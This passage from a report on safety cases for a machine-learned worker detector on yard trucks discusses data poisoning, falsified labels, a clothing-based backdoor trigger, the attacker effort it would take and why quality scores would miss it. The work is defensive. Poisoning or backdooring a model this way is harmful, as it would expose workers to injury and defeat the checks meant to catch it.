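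Honesty is the hardest claim to support. Suppose a second annotator secretly labels a tenth of everyone's images. An honest annotator with 5,000 images and an error rate of 3% would have about 15 wrong labels among the 500 checked. An annotator with the same error rate who also falsified 250 labels would have about 40 and would stand out, but one who falsified only 21 would have about 17, too close to the honest figure to notice. The company can make dishonesty riskier, but the safety argument should not depend on having ruled it out.

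Somebody also has to be responsible for the whole argument. Practitioners told Gopinath and colleagues that teams own individual data sources, models or checks, but nobody owns the whole chain, so a defect can pass through several stages that each look correct. In the yard, the labelling team and the engineers might each assume that the other checks for missing workers.

### Attacks without a probability

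A safety calculation normally multiplies how often a failure happens by how much harm it does. Nobody has measured how often attackers try to poison data, so the company can either assume that an attack succeeds and limit the harm, or estimate what access and effort an attacker would need.

To take the first approach, suppose that people step into the trucks' way 1,000 times a year. The component misses 1% of them, and the bumper switch and speed limit prevent injury in all but one in 1,000 of those cases. The expected number of injuries is

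1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one in 100 years.

If an attack makes the component miss everybody, the rate rises to one injury a year, or about 0.003 a day, for as long as the attack lasts. Four days of attack would add as much risk as a year of normal operation. The company can now compare a better bumper with quicker detection of attacks without knowing how likely an attack is.

The result also holds for attack methods nobody has invented yet. The IET recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences can be severe and there is uncertainty, and both conditions apply here.

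Another reason to assume success is that ordinary checks can depend on errors being rare, and an attacker can keep trying. SCSC describes a data link between several safety-critical systems whose checks were meant to catch occasional errors. When a failed transmitter filled the link with random noise, several messages a second passed the checks by chance, with potentially lethal results. For example, a check that lets through one random message in 65,536 would pass about three a second if noise arrived at 200,000 messages a second.

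But assuming the worst has drawbacks. The speed limit slows every truck every day to guard against an attack that may never come. The safety case also has to limit what it assumes an attacker can do, because an attacker with unlimited powers could disconnect the bumper switch as well. And assuming the worst doesn't help decide whether to protect the annotators' accounts, the label database or the public vision model first.

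Estimating access and effort helps the team decide which data sources to protect first. The team lists who could alter the data, how much they would have to alter and what might stop them. An annotator controls 5,000 labels and might need to falsify a few hundred to make a contractor's jacket work as a trigger, which would take a day or two. Someone who poisons a public vision model needs a backdoor that survives the yard's own training. A passer-by can appear in the experience data but can't choose the labels. On this estimate, the annotators' accounts deserve attention before the public model does. The team can base much of the estimate on evidence, such as access lists and published experiments, and revise it when that evidence changes.

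However, the effort an attack requires doesn't give its probability. An effort estimate leaves out motive, and its figure for the number of records needed comes from experiments on other systems. People can also put a "low" rating from a short discussion into a calculation as if they had measured it. SCSC's assurance levels avoid this last problem because they indicate how rigorous the argument must be rather than measuring likelihood statistically.

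For the yard, it makes sense for the company to assume an attack will succeed when deciding how the truck must behave if its component fails, and to use estimates of the attacker's effort when deciding which data to protect first. The company also needs those estimates to judge how far to plan for someone who attacks the component and the bumper together. It shouldn't use them to claim a lower failure rate.

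### Protection that doesn't depend on the same data

A bumper switch responds to contact and isn't trained on images, so false labels don't affect it. In SCSC's terms, the yard no longer relies completely on the label file, which lowers the dependency rating from high to medium and the assurance level from DSAL 4 to DSAL 3. If the yard applies the tables to training data, only the separate check drops to "recommended", while signatures and comparison with physical measurements remain highly recommended.

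Caution is reasonable because the bumper also has limits. If the brakes act 0.2 seconds after contact and slow the truck by 3 metres per second every second, a truck moving at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second travels another 0.6 metres after contact. At 4 metres per second, it travels about 3.5 metres. A soft bumper that gives way by 0.7 metres would cover the first distance but not the second, so the protection works only in combination with the speed limit.

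A second learned component may be less independent of the first than it looks. Suppose the developers save time by copying the labels from the camera images to the lidar scans. Every worker the annotators overlooked is then missing from both sets of labels. If this makes both components miss the same one worker in 200, the combined miss rate is at least 0.5%, 25 times the 0.02% calculated earlier for independent failures. SCSC warns against common data in training and validation sets and lists ways data can have a common origin, such as shared sources, environments, simulators and tools. The yard's team can use the same list to compare two components, and should add any public model that both started from.

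Even simple protection can depend on data. If the truck looks up its speed limit on a map of the yard, a false satellite position can make it drive fast in a slow zone. If the limit is a number in a settings file, anyone who can edit the file can raise it. A mechanical limiter and a switch wired directly to the brakes avoid both problems.

An attacker may also reach the protective function itself. SCSC cites a 2014 German government report on a steelworks fire, where a cyber attack put the control system into an unsafe state and the safety system could not intervene. To support the fifth claim, the yard therefore needs to show that an attacker who has taken over the truck's main computer still can't stop the bumper switch from working.

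### How much of the argument researchers have studied

Little published research on embedded systems connects these claims. In their 2026 review, Gopinath and colleagues sorted the methods in 27 studies into eight groups. Runtime monitoring was the largest, with 11 studies. Only three studies dealt with the integrity of training data or model updates, and only one dealt with setting data requirements and checking evidence against them, which is how the data stage of AMLAS begins. None covered the whole life cycle from requirements to operation and retraining. The yard's team would therefore have to build its argument from methods that none of these studies tested as a whole.

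Five of the studies combine several measures of data quality into a score, which could look like useful evidence for a safety case. In one experiment, where noise was added to the data, the score fell as prediction errors rose, with a correlation of −0.95. This result gives no reason to expect the score to reveal a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves errors on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

The review's limits affect how to read these counts. It searched three databases for peer-reviewed papers in English, published from January 2020 to February 2026, that contained a term related to trust. It also excluded pure security studies that had no relevant evidence on data quality. The figure of three therefore suggests that few researchers have applied defences against poisoning to embedded systems as part of managing data quality. It does not measure research on poisoning as a whole, much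 of which uses ordinary image collections. One person selected and classified the studies, so another reviewer might have decided some borderline cases differently, although including five rejected studies did not change the main conclusions. Companies may also have built fuller arguments for their own products without publishing them.
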